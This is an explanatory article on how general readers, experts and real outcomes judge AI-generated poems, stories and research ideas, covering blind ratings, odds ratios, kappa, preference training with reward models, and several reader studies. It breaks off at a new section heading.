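# How general readers, experts and real outcomes judge AI-generated writing and research ideas

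## Three kinds of judgement and how preference training uses them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce poems, stories, product descriptions and research proposals. Many studies have asked people to judge this output against human work. The verdicts depend heavily on who the judges are and what they know at the time. General readers have rated AI-written poems at least as highly as human ones. Experts scored AI research ideas above human ideas as written proposals, but the AI ideas lost that lead once researchers had carried out the projects. Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of texts, which tends to make the models produce more of whatever those people prefer.

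### Readers, experts and outcomes

General readers, whom some authors call "lay readers", are people without professional training in the field. Expert judges are people who trained or work in the field, such as publishing researchers, or writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), usually the highest American degree in creative writing. An outcome judgement is one that somebody makes after trying the work out, based on how well it worked. With a chair, for example, a shopper judges the comfort and looks, a cabinetmaker judges the joints, and someone who has used it for five years judges whether it still stands firm.

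Outcomes are not a conclusive test of quality. Somebody still has to judge whether an experiment's results are any good, and a sound project can fail because people carried it out badly. For a poem, it is hard to say what a test would be. Sales and prizes come closest, but sales also depend on advertising and price.

People assess a research idea before its experiments have produced any results, so a high score for feasibility or value is a forecast at that stage, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*. Their survey also ranks the claims that an evaluation can support, from lowest to highest: surface plausibility, which concerns only an output's style or appearance, correctness under defined checks, and a real scientific contribution. The literature on AI writing repeatedly draws a similar distinction between surface appeal, which readers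 notice quickly, and substance, which takes training, time or testing to detect.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

When two verdicts on the same work differ, it matters what changed between them.

Two people can disagree after looking at the same object for about the same time. For example, a shopper may like a chair that a cabinetmaker does not. The difference then reflects their training or taste, and we need a separate argument to show that the cabinetmaker's judgement is the one to trust.

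Sometimes the kind of judge stays the same and the evidence changes. In the research-idea case, experts scored the proposals and experts scored the finished projects, and the experts' verdict changed. This comparison doesn't show how general readers would judge, so people are wrong when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as proof that experts see through AI text that fools the public.

Sometimes the only change is that the same judge looks more closely. The cabinetmaker who glanced at the chair now turns it over, tests every joint and finds a flaw. The flaw was there all along, and nobody has used the chair in the meantime. Similarly, a reviewer may go back to an AI-written paper and check each reference.

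Real studies rarely change one thing at a time. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked MFA-trained and general readers to judge the same pairs of texts, but they paid the MFA readers $75 or $100 for each batch of ten comparisons and the general readers about $15 an hour. The higher fee may well have led the MFA readers to read more slowly. When a study compares judgements of a research idea before and after it is carried out, the document changes as well as the evidence, because the earlier judges read a plan and the later ones read about a finished project. The best-known poetry result comes from blind ratings by general readers alone, a design that makes none of the three comparisons until somebody adds another set of judges.

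### How studies collect judgements

In a blind evaluation, nobody tells the judges who or what produced the work, because knowing could change their scores. Suppose an editor sends the same sonnet to two groups, and one copy carries the note "written by a language model". If that copy scores a point lower, the note lowered the score, because the poem was the same.

Blinding hides whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but the style can still reveal it. If every AI proposal uses the same tidy headings, an experienced judge may guess the source, or may simply reward the tidiness. Some studies therefore rewrite all the texts in a common style before anyone rates them. Zhang and colleagues treat blinding and this style normalisation as joint controls for presentation.

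Judges can rate work on a scale. Suppose one reader gives story A 6 out of 7 and story B 5, and a stricter reader gives them 3 and 2. Both prefer A by one point, but the stricter reader gives A a lower score than the first reader gives B. If different people rate different stories, differences in score can reflect the raters' strictness as well as the stories' quality.

A forced choice avoids the problem because readers only have to say which of two texts is better. But a reader who thinks both are dreadful must still pick one, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

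Chakrabarty and colleagues used blind forced choice, which takes care to set up. They randomised the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left. For writing quality, readers saw only the two excerpts; for style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded participants who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison.

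### Odds ratios and kappa

Studies often report forced choices as odds. If general readers pick the AI text in 60 of 100 trials, their odds of picking it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If experts pick it in 25 of 100, their odds are 25 to 75, or one third. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by the other, so here it is 1.5 divided by one third, which is 4.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. In this example, general readers pick the AI text 2.4 times as often as experts (60 versus 25), not 4.5 times as often.

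Chakrabarty and colleagues report a different ratio that is easy to misread. They enter each judgement in the data twice, once for each text, and divide the odds that readers choose the AI text by the odds that they choose the human text. If the AI text wins two trials in three, those odds are 2 and 0.5, and the ratio is 4: the square of the plain odds. To recover the win rate, take the square root of the ratio and divide it by one plus that root. Here that gives 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Someone who took the 4 for plain odds of four to one would conclude that the AI text wins 80% of the time. (The conversion is exact for a single AI writer and approximate where the study averages over several.)

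Agreement between judges needs its own measure, because judges who choose at random will still agree quite often. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* makes the point with coins: *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* has two observers classify cases by tossing fair coins, and they agree half the time. The kappa statistic removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

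If two judges agree on 70 of 100 pairs and would agree on 50 by chance, their kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* interprets kappa as the agreement that remains after removing chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

Chance agreement rises above one half when both judges favour the same option. If two judges each choose the AI text in 90 of 100 pairs, they would be expected to agree on 82 pairs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 84, kappa is only 0.11. When more than two people judge each pair of texts, researchers use an extension called Fleiss' kappa, which averages the agreement over all pairs of judges.

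Many authors describe the numbers in words, using the bands of the statisticians Landis and Koch: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, and substantial up to 0.80. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify shoulder injuries, uses these bands but describes them as arbitrary.

A group can have a clear preference even when kappa is low. Suppose every reader in a large panel has a 60% chance of picking the AI text, independently of the other readers and whatever the pair. Any two readers will agree 52% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance given that preference, so kappa is zero. Over thousands of trials, the panel's preference for AI text would still be clear. A high kappa can also mislead, because judges can agree closely when they share a bias.

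### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training

There are two broad ways to change how a language model writes. In-context prompting changes the text given to the model but not its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen texts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning, using models that have since been replaced by newer ones. For prompting, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same brief as the human writers, which contained 20 excerpts from a famous author, a description of the author's style and a description of the new passage's content. For fine-tuning, they cut the complete works of 30 living authors into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained one copy of GPT-4o per author to write the passages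 from their descriptions, and kept the test passages out of the training data.

In that kind of fine-tuning, the model learns to predict an author's next word, and no judge takes part. Preference training also changes the model's weights, but it uses people's choices between outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that a model trained by imitation learns a specific response word by word, while a model trained on preferences learns which whole responses are better, and so also what to avoid. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

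**Collecting pairs.** The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one. Much of the method's appeal is that judges find this far easier than writing a good response themselves. The preferred response is labelled "chosen" in the data. Lambert stresses that this only means it was better than the alternative, and both responses may be wrong.

**Fitting a reward model.** The reward model is usually a second language model with a small added layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The usual way to tie r to the judges' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text a hidden strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers a to b at a's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)), gives

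P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the prompt asks for a short poem about rain. Text a rhymes neatly, text b is plainer and odder, and the judge picks a. The half-trained reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers a is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice, here 0.37. If the judge had picked b, with a predicted probability of 31%, the penalty would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty over the whole dataset. If an adjustment widened the gap for this pair to 1.4, the predicted chance of a would rise to 80% and the penalty would fall to 0.22.

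The probability of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69% as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 1.2 doesn't measure how good a poem is in absolute terms. The gap is the logarithm of the odds from the previous section, so a text that wins two trials in three has a lead of ln 2, about 0.69.

**Training the language model.** The language model now produces batches of responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from rewards, then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. No person needs to read these responses. Developers limit this training because optimising too hard for an imperfect score eventually stops improving the text or makes it worse (over-optimisation). Direct Preference Optimization, a popular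 shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses that judges compared, so it depends just as much on their choices.

### Whose choices the reward model fits

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the score in the formula stands for whatever aspects of a response the judges happened to be using. Nothing in the formula limits these to quality, and some are not what a developer would want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and within a particular culture. It gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

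The rain poems show how much the training signal depends on who judges. Suppose seven of ten general readers choose the neat poem, but only three of ten MFA writers do. The gap that best fits the general readers' choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the neat poem. For the writers it is the same size in favour of the odd one, so the two groups' choices would push the language model in opposite directions. Pooling the votes does not resolve this. If 90 general readers and 10 writers vote in those proportions, the neat poem gets 66 of 100 votes, and the writers' objection only reduces its lead from 0.85 to 0.66.

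The usual test of a reward model will not reveal the problem either if the developer uses new pairs judged by the same panel. A model that accurately predicts general readers' preferences will pass even if the writers disagree with those preferences.

Labels do not have to come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers alongside ordinary annotators, and argues that the choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. A verifier, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, comes close to an outcome judgement, but there is no comparable check for a poem. Lambert describes training with verifiers as the newest main branch of the field. He adds that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models, so outsiders can seldom tell whose taste a chatbot's prose reflects.

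## Blind ratings by general readers alone

The best-known evidence that the public likes AI writing comes from two poetry experiments by Porter and Machery (2024). They took five poems by each of ten English-language poets from an online database. The poets ranged from Geoffrey Chaucer in the fourteenth century to Dorothea Lasky, born in 1978, and included Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T.S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. Porter and Machery then told ChatGPT 3.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced, to write short poems in the style of each poet. They used the first five it produced for each, without selecting the best or giving the model feedback.

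Köbis and Mossink had tested GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, and found that readers could recognise its poems as AI-written when the researchers drew them at random, but not when a person had selected the best ones beforehand.

### Guessing who wrote a poem

In the first experiment, 1,634 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each read ten poems, including five by one of the poets and five AI imitations of that poet. For each poem, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the 16,340 guesses, 46.6% were right, slightly fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Because half the poems were real, readers must have called the AI poems human about 7 percentage points more often than the real ones. With this many guesses, that gap is much too large to be explained by chance. The five poems that readers least often judged to be human were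 all by real poets.

Readers agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa was 0.005). Most were close to guessing, with a slight shared tendency to answer wrongly. Rhyme may explain part of this tendency. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems and 40% of the human ones, and readers were somewhat more likely to call a fully rhymed poem human, perhaps because they assumed a machine would rhyme badly. Porter and Machery call this evidence only suggestive because it missed the strict significance threshold they had set in advance.

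Participants who read more poetry did no better. But about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge, so this result can't show how a poet or a critic would have done.

### Rating the poems

For their second experiment, Porter and Machery recruited 696 new people. Everyone read the same ten poems, five by humans and five by AI, and rated each on 14 seven-point scales, one for overall quality and 13 for specific qualities such as rhythm, imagery, beauty and originality. The researchers told one group that human poets had written all the poems and another that an AI had. They told the third group nothing about who wrote the poems, so only that group's ratings were strictly blind.

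The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human poems on overall quality, averaged over the three groups, although Porter and Machery had predicted that a poem's real author would make no difference to its ratings. The largest gap was for rhythm, at 1.17 points. The AI poems scored higher on every quality except originality, where the two sets scored about the same.

The experiment produced nearly 7,000 ratings of overall quality, but they cover only ten poems, so the results are less precise than they may appear. If one of the five human poems was unusually dull, adding readers would not correct for that. A more cautious approach is to count poems instead of ratings. All five AI poems scored above all five human ones on overall quality. If authorship made no difference, that ordering would occur by chance once in 252 times, since there are 252 ways to choose five poems out of ten.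 Porter and Machery also fitted statistical models that allow for differences between individual poems. In those models, the AI lead still passed their strict threshold on nine of the 14 qualities and was suggestive on four more.

So luck is an unlikely explanation, but the ratings may still reflect which poets were chosen for imitation. Each poet appeared only once among the ten, with either a real poem or an imitation. Readers rated ChatGPT's imitations of Plath, Walt Whitman and Lord Byron and a real poem by Eliot, but they never saw an imitation of Eliot for comparison. One might also have scored badly, and a real Byron poem might have scored well.

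Participants also worked quickly. They received $2.00, which Porter and Machery put at $11.99 an hour, so a typical session lasted about ten minutes. In that time they read ten poems and answered 15 questions about each (the 14 scales and one on rhyme). They had about a minute per poem and presumably spent most of it on the questions, so their ratings record first impressions.

### Why the imitations did better

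Porter and Machery think the AI poems got higher ratings because they were easier to understand. The Plath imitation is about sadness and the Whitman imitation is about the beauty of nature, which a newcomer can see on one reading. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", by contrast, is a 1915 satire of a newspaper that no longer exists. It compares the paper's readers to a field of corn and refers to a seventeenth-century French moralist. When participants in the guessing experiment explained their answers, 144 explanations said that a human poem didn't make sense, or something similar, compared with 29 for AI poems.

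On this account, the preference also explains the bad guesses. Readers expect to enjoy human poems more than AI poems, so when they enjoy the easy poem, they conclude that a human wrote it. Porter and Machery tested this on readers who had no information about authorship. The odds that these readers called a human poem human were about two thirds of the odds that they called an AI poem human. The difference disappeared once the statistical model accounted for how highly each reader had rated each poem. The best predictor of a "human" guess was a group of ratings for how well the poem conveyed an image, a mood or a theme.

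That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because readers who already suspect that a human wrote a poem may score it more generously. The groups with labels show that beliefs about authorship do change scores. Readers rated each poem before guessing whether a human wrote it, but after the first poem they knew they would be asked to guess.

Porter and Machery also didn't vary difficulty on purpose. They could have added simple, friendly poems by living people, like those in greeting cards and popular anthologies. If general readers also rated those above Eliot's, the result would mainly reflect a preference for easy poems, including the AI ones, over hard ones. The choice of human poems makes this explanation more likely. Some of the poets wrote centuries ago, in English that is hard for newcomers. The researchers also left out each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used,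 which made readers less likely to recognise a poem but probably also removed the ones that general readers like best.

Porter and Machery suggest that the human poems' difficulty is part of their appeal, because difficult poems reward close study. That may well be true, but no panel of poets or critics rated these ten poems. The poets' fame is a weak substitute for such ratings, since it rests mostly on other poems. The MFA study from the previous section did include trained judges, and its general readers also often rated the AI's writing quality higher, even before fine-tuning, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*.

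### Short stories

Sears and Weisberg of Villanova University published a similar experiment with fiction in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and each AI story had a theme similar to that of a human one. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026). A preprint of the work, *Bot or not*, reports a result in the same direction for 1,498 readers. Its abstract gives no version of ChatGPT, so the result is hard to compare with results for other models.

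Each reader saw only one story. If readers were spread evenly, each story had about 280 of them, so strict and lenient readers should roughly balance out. The small number of stories is a bigger weakness. Even if all three AI stories beat all three human ones, luck in the choice of stories would produce that result one time in 20 if there were no real difference between AI and human stories.

In two further experiments, 905 adults read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to tell which was which. About 40% were right in one experiment and about 52% in the other. *Bot or not* concludes that people did no better than chance, though in the experiment with the lower figure they did worse, as the poetry readers had. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about literature did not. Digital Trends' *Study finds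 readers rate AI-written stories higher* takes this as a hint that people can learn to spot AI prose, which would be a separate skill from judging whether a story is good.

LiFO, like Porter and Machery, gives ease of reading as the likely reason for the preference. Nobody has tested this explanation by making some of the stories harder to read.

Several smaller tests also favour AI. Farrell (2026) had 20 readers compare one story by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia with two by ChatGPT-4o. The AI texts received higher average ratings and more readers preferred them, but the differences were modest. With only 20 readers, this is at most weak evidence, and because two of the three stories were by ChatGPT, a reader choosing a favourite at random would pick an AI text two times in three. Farrell also found no link between readers' preferences and age, gender, education or reading habits,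 but only a very strong link would show up in a group this small.

In an informal poll on his blog in August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on the theme of a demon and asked visitors to rate them and guess whether a human or an AI had written each one (Lawrence, 2025). He and three other established authors wrote four of the stories and ChatGPT 5 wrote the rest, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that visitors could not reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI stories. Lawrence had told the AI to swear in some of its stories so that bad language would not give the humans away. But the voters were self-selected, and visitors to a fantasy writer's blog do not represent the general public. The human authors also wrote their stories fairly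 quickly. Perhaps the biggest problem is that Lawrence asked people to consider both the quality of the writing and whether they believed a human had written it, so the two judgments are difficult to separate.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 100 students write one short story each, from 100 prompts that asked for something entertaining, and gave the same prompts to ChatGPT. Their 380 readers found the AI stories about as novel and entertaining as the students' stories, but were less "transported" by them (caught up in the world of the story). This conflicts with Sears and Weisberg's experiment, in which readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing than human ones. Differences in the ChatGPT version, the stories or the questions might explain the conflict.

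Taken at face value, these studies imply that general readers rate ChatGPT's writing above that of famous poets but no higher than that of a group of students. This would be very odd if the ratings measured literary skill, but less so if they mostly measure how easy a text is to read, since a student's entertaining short story is probably easy to read too.

### Liking the text and liking the label

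Researchers separate readers' response to the text from the effect of the label by varying the two independently, which means misinforming some readers about who wrote the text. Suppose an AI story scores 5.4 with a human label and 5.0 with an AI label, while a human story scores 5.1 and 4.7 respectively. These readers rate the AI story 0.3 points higher than the human story when both carry the same label, and they rate each story 0.4 points higher when told that a human wrote it.

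Porter and Machery, and Sears and Weisberg, both found this pattern. In the poetry experiment, people rated overall quality 0.81 points lower when told that an AI had written the poems than when told that poets had. Apart from the effect of the label, ChatGPT's poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human poems. If the two effects simply add up, a correctly labeled ChatGPT poem would still have scored about a quarter of a point higher than a correctly labeled human poem.

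Chu and his co-author found that stories by the then latest version of ChatGPT were nearly as good as human ones, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Readers marked a story down when they thought an AI had written it, whether or not this was true. With the stories so close in quality, even a small penalty from honest labels would turn the human stories' slight lead into a clear one.

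The penalty for an AI label seems to depend little on the content. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes five experiments in which researchers gave people poems and stories by ChatGPT under a human or an AI label. Across thousands of participants, readers consistently gave lower ratings when they thought a machine had written the text. The researchers varied the mood, the narration (first or third person) and the characters (humans, animals, aliens or robots), but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Haverals and Martin (2025) found the same preference for a human label, and it was even stronger in the language models they used as judges. The reader's attitude does make some difference. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as ChatGPT's.

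*Know Your Author* (2026), however, reports a null result. This could mean that labels had no effect on the study's readers, that there were too few readers to detect an effect, or that they paid no attention to the label. The larger body of experiments outweighs this single result, but it is a reason not to assume that the penalty is constant.

A rating also doesn't show how much money or work a reader would give to keep reading. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and showed the first half to 654 people. They told half the readers that an AI had written it and let the other half believe Brown had. Readers rated what they had read, then said how much money and work they would give to read the ending. The AI label lowered the ratings but not the amount of money or work readers would give.

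Everyone in that experiment read the same AI text, so it cannot show whether people would pay more for a human story. It does suggest that some of the label penalty is an opinion about AI that people express in surveys, and that this opinion affects them less when they want to know how a story ends. Blind ratings avoid the penalty, so they are a better measure of how people respond to the words, but they poorly predict how the same people would rate a book with "written by AI" on the cover.

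### Whether length matters

The texts discussed so far are all short. The human-written poems in Porter and Machery's study had fewer than 30 lines each, and Lawrence's stories would each fill about a page. The appeal of AI prose may fade in longer texts. A smooth style that pleases for 350 words may become monotonous after 20 pages, and a long story has to keep its characters consistent and bring its plot to an end.

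A 2026 literary translation study seems to support this. Its readers saw 8,000-word excerpts, more than 20 times the length of Lawrence's stories, and favoured the human translations over the AI ones.

But the task changed along with the length. A translation takes its plot, characters and most of its images from the original, so these are the same in the human and AI versions. Readers of two translations are therefore comparing phrasing, tone and emotional accuracy, while Sears and Weisberg's readers were comparing whole stories, including what happened in them. AI might lose at translation at any length, because it handles an author's voice badly or because the human translators were very good. It might equally win with an original story of 8,000 words. The change of task also complicates the easy-reading explanation, because ChatGPT could choose a simple subject for its Plath poem, while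 a translation system has to translate whatever the novelist wrote, however difficult.

One of the researchers behind the MFA study expects length to matter less, at least for imitations of an author's style. The researcher told the University of Michigan School of Information that they were fairly confident readers' preference for the fine-tuned model's imitations would carry over to full novels, because an author's voice shows up quickly. This is a reasonable guess about voice, but it doesn't cover plot or structure, which a passage of a few hundred words barely tests.

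To isolate the effect of length, an experiment could use a set of long works, some by people and some by AI, and show some readers only the opening page of each and others the whole text. If readers rated the AI works higher on the opening page but not on the whole text, length would probably explain the difference. This would take much more of each reader's time than the poetry ratings, which took about ten minutes per person for all ten poems. A reader who takes four minutes over 1,000 words would need more than half an hour for a single work of 8,000.

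## Statistical models of what different readers reward

General readers have often preferred AI fiction and poetry to human work, but literary critics have strongly preferred the human texts. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that much of this disagreement arises because readers want different things. They reused ratings from five earlier studies, covering 1,471 texts and 101 readers, and modelled each reader's choices separately.

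| Dataset | AI / human texts | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by BART, a small language model | 61 / 61 | 68 business students | Readers favoured AI 58% of the time |
| HANNA, stories from one-line prompts | 960 / 96 | 10 crowd workers | Human stories scored higher |
| A comic duel with a pterodactyl | 60 / 5 | 10 creative writing students | Readers favoured AI 23% of the time |
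| Patricio Pron against GPT-4 | 120 / 60 | 6 critics and scholars | Readers favoured AI 13% of the time |
| *New Yorker* plots | 36 / 12 | 7 writers, teachers and literary agents | Readers favoured AI 2% of the time |

General readers did not always prefer the AI writing. HANNA's crowd workers preferred the human stories, probably because its AI stories came from old systems, the best of which was a version of GPT-2. In the pterodactyl set, GPT-4 outscored the human writers on most measures, but 11 other models, many of them much weaker, lowered the AI share.

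### One model per reader

Marco and colleagues first computed 17 numbers for each text. Several describe its sentences, including their average length, how much that length varies ("sentence rhythm") and how deeply their clauses are nested. The SMOG index estimates the years of schooling needed to understand a text by counting words of three or more syllables. Other features measure how positive the mood is and how much it shifts, how evenly the text covers its themes, how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning, how many kinds of rhetorical device appear, and how well a small language model can predict the words.

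The five studies used different scales, so the researchers added up each reader's marks for a text and rescaled the totals to run from 0 (that reader's lowest) to 1 (the highest). If a reader's totals ran from 10 to 30, a text with 25 would get 0.75. They then paired up texts that the same reader had scored differently and subtracted one text's 17 numbers from the other's. They used a model to predict from those 17 differences which text the reader had scored higher.

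The study used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction by applying a series of tests to a pair of texts, such as whether text A's sentences are at least four words longer than text B's. The forests did better than logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. This suggests that readers respond to combinations of features.

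The forests' accuracy is hard to judge. Marco and colleagues show it only in a chart of F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, and give no average in the text. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on balanced pairs like these. The researchers tested each forest on pairs it had not seen, but those pairs could include texts it had seen in other pairs. The 120 texts scored by one critic can form up to 7,140 pairs. If the researchers held out pairs instead of whole texts, a forest could do well just by learning which texts that critic liked.

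Each forest also gives every feature an importance value, based on how much the feature helps to sort the pairs. Suppose text A wins 50 of 100 pairs. The usual measure of disorder, Gini impurity, is then 1 − 0.5² − 0.5², or 0.5. A tree then splits the pairs by whether A has the longer sentences. If A wins 40 of the 50 pairs where it does and 10 of the 50 where it doesn't, impurity falls to 0.32 in each half, a drop of 0.18. The importance of sentence length is the average of such drops over all the trees.

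Finally, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the readers into two groups based on how similar their importance values were. The method had no information about who was an expert, but it put most of the business students and crowd workers in one group and most of the critics and professional writers in the other. The creative writing students were spread across both.

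### What the two groups seemed to reward

In the mostly lay group, the features that best predicted choices were sentence length, nesting of clauses, variety of vocabulary and the SMOG readability index. Marco and colleagues describe these readers as focused on the surface and drawn to elaborate prose that has a rich vocabulary but stays accessible. In the mostly expert group, the best predictors were the spread of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety, the level of emotion and how it changed, and the links between neighbouring sentences.

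Importance values show that a feature helps predict a reader's choice, but not whether the reader prefers more or less of it. To find the direction, the researchers compared the average features of the texts each group tended to prefer. Pron's synopses, which the critics tended to prefer, were much less cheerful than GPT-4's (0.05 against 0.78 on the sentiment scale), varied more in mood, and had less similarity between adjacent sentences. But GPT-4 used slightly more kinds of rhetorical device than Pron, so the critics' choices can't simply reflect a liking for rhetorical variety.

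The importance values don't show whether readers liked or disliked a feature, which also weakens a claim about originality. Marco and colleagues suggest that readers in general may value originality, since predictability was similarly important for both groups. But the values would be just as similar if one group preferred predictable texts and the other avoided them.

A more basic problem with the "lexically rich" part of the lay profile is that the figures behind it are evidently miscalculated. The vocabulary measure divides the number of words in a text by the number of segments it falls into, so it can't be negative. Yet the AI film synopses average −239 and the human ones −646, and the researchers interpreted the "less negative" figure as richer vocabulary. The calculation went wrong perhaps because the synopses are only about 80 words long. Until someone corrects it, there is little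 reason to think these readers rewarded a rich vocabulary. The SMOG figures are also questionable, because the index is meant for samples of 30 sentences and a synopsis of this kind has about three.

### The two datasets that experts judged

Almost everything in the expert profile comes from 13 people and two earlier contests, both with models that newer ones have since replaced.

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) adapted a well-known psychological test of creativity to fiction. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 ways to measure a story's creativity, which the researchers reduced to 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story works on more than one level of meaning. The researchers then summarized the plots of 12 *New Yorker* stories, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux,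 in one sentence each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every sentence. Ten experts (seven in Marco and colleagues' version of the data) judged the stories without knowing their source, with three experts judging each story.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The gap was widest on levels of meaning, where the *New Yorker* stories passed 89% of the time and GPT-4's passed 11%. It was narrower on coherence, where the *New Yorker* stories passed 92% of the time and Claude's passed 56%. When the experts ranked the four stories that shared a plot, they put the human one first in 89% of cases. They agreed moderately on single tests (average kappa 0.41) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (correlation 0.69).

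These are big differences, but the comparison favored the human stories. A leading magazine had chosen them from a great many submissions, while the AI stories went through no such selection. The models also tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts, up to 20 times, until the lengths matched, which probably hurt the pacing. Stories by amateurs would have been a useful intermediate comparison. The researchers considered adding some but found them expensive to collect and worried that paid amateurs would secretly use AI.

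In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) compared the prize-winning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4 Turbo. Each invented 30 film titles, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. Pron wrote in Spanish, and GPT-4 wrote one version in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 on qualities such as originality, attractiveness and whether the author had a voice of their own.

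Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, roughly double GPT-4's score. For originality of style, he scored 1.70, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times, but never from two judges for the same text. It scored higher with Pron's titles than with its own, by 57% for originality of style. Pron disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to take them in unexpected directions, and his scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

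Because the judges had only two authors to tell apart, they got better at spotting GPT-4 as they read, so their later scores may partly reflect their opinion of AI. The contest also had just one human writer, Pron, so a critic who disliked his style would have judged all 60 of his texts differently.

More recent models may do better than either contest suggests, but Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that the weaknesses in the *New Yorker* experiment have persisted as models improved in other ways. Much of the evidence concerns repetitive plots. In one study, a single model given a single prompt wrote 11,800 stories, most of which followed the same small-town storyline. Elkins adds that models write quite differently when researchers fine-tune them or change the settings, so some of the weakness may come from how people use them.

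### What else differed between the panels

Marco and colleagues conclude that experts and general readers have different priorities, but no dataset had both groups judging the same texts. The business students read 80-word synopses, which have hardly any room for a theme to develop or a mood to change, while the experts read texts of 600 to 2,400 words. If the experts had read the synopses, the random forests fitted to their judgments might well have relied on sentence length and simple words too, because little else varied.

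The groups also answered different questions, which may matter even more. The business students scored each synopsis on creativity, readability, relevance, understandability and attractiveness, and the researchers added the five scores together. Two of the five directly measure ease of reading, so readability was likely to help predict the total. The *New Yorker* experts were asked about clichés, subtext and emotional balance. The Pron contest's designers deliberately left grammar and coherence out of their scoring because they considered language models already good at them. The differences between the two profiles therefore partly reflect differences in the questions.

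The creative writing students fell in between, which could be an effect of training. It could also be because they too read their own set of stories and answered their own set of questions.

Even for a single reader, a feature can predict choices without influencing them. The critics preferred Pron to GPT-4 nearly every time, so anything that distinguished Pron's writing would have predicted their choices. If they disliked GPT-4's texts for their clichés, which none of the 17 features counts, the forest would still have given weight to features that differed between the two writers, such as sentence rhythm or mood. The feature values for this dataset are also uncertain. Marco and colleagues describe the stories they analysed as English, but two thirds of the texts in the Pron contest were originally Spanish, so the values must come from either translations or tools built mainly for English.

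Some of this would be easy to fix. Researchers could give critics the film synopses, with the business students' questions, and check whether the critics' forests still resembled those of other experts. If they did, that would be much better evidence for an effect of expertise than the current clusters are.

### The ease-of-reading explanation

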